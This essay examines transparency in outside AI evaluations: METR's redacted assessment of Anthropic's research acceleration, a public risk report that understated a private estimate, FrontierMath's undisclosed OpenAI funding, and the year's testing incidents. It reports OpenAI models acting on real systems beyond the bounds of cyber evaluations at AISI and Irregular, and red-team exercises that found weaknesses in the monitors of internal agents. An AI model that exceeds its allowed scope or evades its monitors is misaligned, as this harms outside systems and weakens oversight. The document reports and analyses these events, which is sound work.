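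According to METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included measurements from each stage of training, the computing power spent on each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

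Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore worked mainly from figures that Anthropic had produced. Buck distinguishes between assessors who generate facts, for example by testing a model, and those who analyse facts supplied by others. The two groups need different skills and miss different problems. An analyst can notice that a company has drawn the wrong conclusion from its benchmark scores, but may not notice that the scores came from a faulty test.

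### Twice as fast, with a wide margin

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

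That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

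METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

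These results cover tasks that software can grade, and Chan and Huamani report that METR cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. The public report includes all of this, along with the disagreements, and gives a much fuller account of uncertainty than the developers' reports from spring 2025.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

According to a notice at the top of the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's most important conclusions did depend on it. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and describes other redactions where they occur. Some redactions were difficult to describe because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

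Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by Brinsa, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the secrecy on commercial grounds as well. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

The public benchmark analysis is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. METR chose a figure around two partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot examine, so the redactions fall where the public evidence is weakest. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is one of its most worrying findings, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. Readers therefore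 cannot judge whether METR looked for bottlenecks in the right places.

Buck's definition of "evidence-laundering" helps distinguish the two findings. An assessor who reports a plain fact that readers cannot check, such as a benchmark score, is not laundering evidence, because readers need only trust the assessor not to lie. The bottleneck finding requires more trust, because readers must accept an interpretation of facts they have not seen. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might have interpreted it differently.

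Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious. If other developers learned how to speed up their research from a report on the dangers of faster AI research, the report would make the problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served. An arbitrator like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could review each redaction. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, suggested that Congress should demand the full report. A small cleared audience could check METR's interpretation without giving competitors the details.

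Cotra had argued in September, before the report came out, that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Cotra, who works for METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion depends on some interpretation, because METR's comparison period may not have been the fastest sustained period of progress before AI began to contribute. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, doubling it would be less remarkable. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that current models had already produced the required acceleration.

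### One risk report in two versions

On the same day, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR judged the risk and also compared Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was a speedup factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

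The public statement was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because it described 1.97 as "not yet" 2, the number in the company's own policy, when the difference is very small. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The missing sentence about uncertainty would not have helped a competitor train a model, so the usual argument for confidentiality is weak here.

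Finding this took an outsider who had both versions and permission to compare them publicly, because readers could not have detected it from the public report alone. The correction came 12 weeks after the original statement, which is a long time if progress really has doubled.

METR had meanwhile reviewed a different part of the same risk report under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes, mostly clearer wording, that left the conclusions the same.

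METR has made such statements before, though not always in the same place. After METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, Sato replied to a reader online with a list of what METR had left out, including details of OpenAI's "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead has a general statement near the beginning.

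| METR document | What the developer could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review the text before publication | None affected the conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approve which non-public evidence appeared | None were important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | There were none |
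| Review of the automated research section, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | The review describes all the important ones |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | They covered most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had its strongest rights over the October review, including a veto, but removed nothing. Under a narrower right to redact non-public information, it withheld a great deal from readers of the acceleration assessment. The subject matter explains much of the difference. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the risk report, so their review, which they called "relatively lightweight", contained fewer secrets. Readers therefore need to know both what a developer could remove and what it did remove. A veto is still worse in one respect, because if Anthropic had used it, there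 would have been no review to disclose that it had.

Redactions can also be harmless. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR compared an unredacted version of the report with the one Anthropic planned to publish. The public version had five labelled redactions, and METR judged that readers lost little from them.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

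In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. A contract prevented Epoch from disclosing that OpenAI had funded the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. A revised version of Epoch's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support.

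That acknowledgement did not disclose that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI's access became widely known only in January 2025, after a complaint on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who contributed problems. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

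Later that month, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch arranged to withhold the solutions to a set of about 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could use them to check the company's models. It also promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start.

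None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But somebody who read the original paper in November would have assumed that no developer had seen them, which was a large part of the benchmark's appeal, and would have had no reason to ask. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its plans quiet before a launch, but Epoch could have named its funder without revealing any of the problems or how o3 worked. The case for secrecy was much weaker than Anthropic's case for hiding details of its training, and disclosure would have been much easier, since it needed only a sentence or two in the paper.

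Withholding the solutions to some questions gives outsiders a reason to believe a score even when the developer paid for the test, provided that the evaluator reports results on those questions separately. This is a different problem from the one the disclosure addressed.

### Incidents at two testing partners

In July 2026, OpenAI's models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations run by two outside testers, the UK's AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI had given the models internet access to make the test more realistic, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline but misconfigured it. In both cases, models trying to complete an exercise took actions on real systems outside it.

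OpenAI published an account of both on 4 August, from which it is possible to reconstruct who knew what:

- **25 July:** AISI's evaluation began.
- **28 July:** AISI's security monitoring detected unusual activity, and staff contained it within about an hour.
- **29 July:** Irregular notified OpenAI of its incident.
- **3 August:** AISI told OpenAI what had happened.
- **4 August:** OpenAI informed the public. AISI also published its own account.

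The public thus learned of AISI's incident within a day of OpenAI learning of it, and of Irregular's after six days. Disclosure was quick, given that Irregular's audit was still under way. Parts of the account were therefore provisional, including the statement that Irregular had found no effects beyond the data of the one website involved.

OpenAI's account focused on its own part in the events. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved models from another developer, which OpenAI did not name. Irregular had also reported related incidents involving other labs, but OpenAI gave no details. A company has good reason not to speak for its competitors, so readers who want to know how common such incidents are need the testers' own reports, covering every model they tested.

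OpenAI emphasised that the models were running under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards, and that the testing environments had contributed to the problem. AISI accepted that its unclear instructions were a possible cause. Still, an incident during a test is evidence about the model as well as the tester. A final report that gave only the share of exercises completed would omit one of the evaluator's most useful findings.

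The August account contained no final conditions for evaluators. OpenAI promised to review, within weeks, how it identifies risky evaluations and agrees on their scope, and how it considers requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, monitoring, how passwords and other credentials are handled, when to stop a test, and how quickly evaluators must report an incident. Irregular, which had paused its evaluations, was preparing a paper on safe testing practices.

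Most of these conditions would protect outsiders with little harm to the evaluation. Faster notification is one example, since AISI took six days to message OpenAI about its discovery. Requiring OpenAI to approve internet access and lowered safeguards needs more care, because a model tested offline with its safeguards on may seem less capable than it is, and OpenAI benefits from a reassuring result. OpenAI could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing its criteria for approval, and evaluators could list any refused requests in their reports. Without that list, readers would see a low score and not know that the evaluator had wanted to run a harder test.

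### Three weeks to find a weakness

Evaluators seldom have as long as three weeks for an assessment. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its employees spent that long attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

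METR disclosed how long the exercise took and how many people worked on it, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is. Finding several weaknesses in three weeks is good evidence that the monitoring was flawed, and a longer exercise could only have found more. Finding none in that time would have been much weaker evidence that the monitoring was secure. The March exercise also covered only a subset of Anthropic's systems, so it gives no assurance about the others.

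Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight", which is less informative. It is an honest warning, but a reader cannot tell whether the review took two days or two weeks. There is almost never a good reason to keep the time spent secret. A developer might not want competitors to know when it finished training a model, but an evaluator can give the hours worked without the dates.

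### Why these cases became public

These assessments are poor guides to what usually happens because of how they became known. Anthropic chose to invite METR and let it describe the redactions. FrontierMath's funding attracted attention because o3's score was so surprising, and the contract might have gone unnoticed if the score had been less impressive. AISI discovered its incident because its monitoring worked, so a tester with worse monitoring would have had nothing to report.

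These cases show that a developer can give a critic access, and that an evaluator can publish a conclusion while disclosing that the best evidence is missing. The cases are no guide to how many contracts still forbid evaluators from naming a funder, or how many assessments end without a public report. METR also appears in most of them, and it has more money and is better known than most evaluators, which must help when it negotiates.

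To estimate how often these things happen, researchers would need a list of assessments compiled before anyone knew the results. Developers and evaluators could register each assessment when they sign the contract, recording its subject, its expected length and the developer's rights over publication, but omitting confidential product names. Anyone could then count how many led to a published report. If a developer suppressed an assessment, the register would show an entry without a report, and others could ask the developer why.
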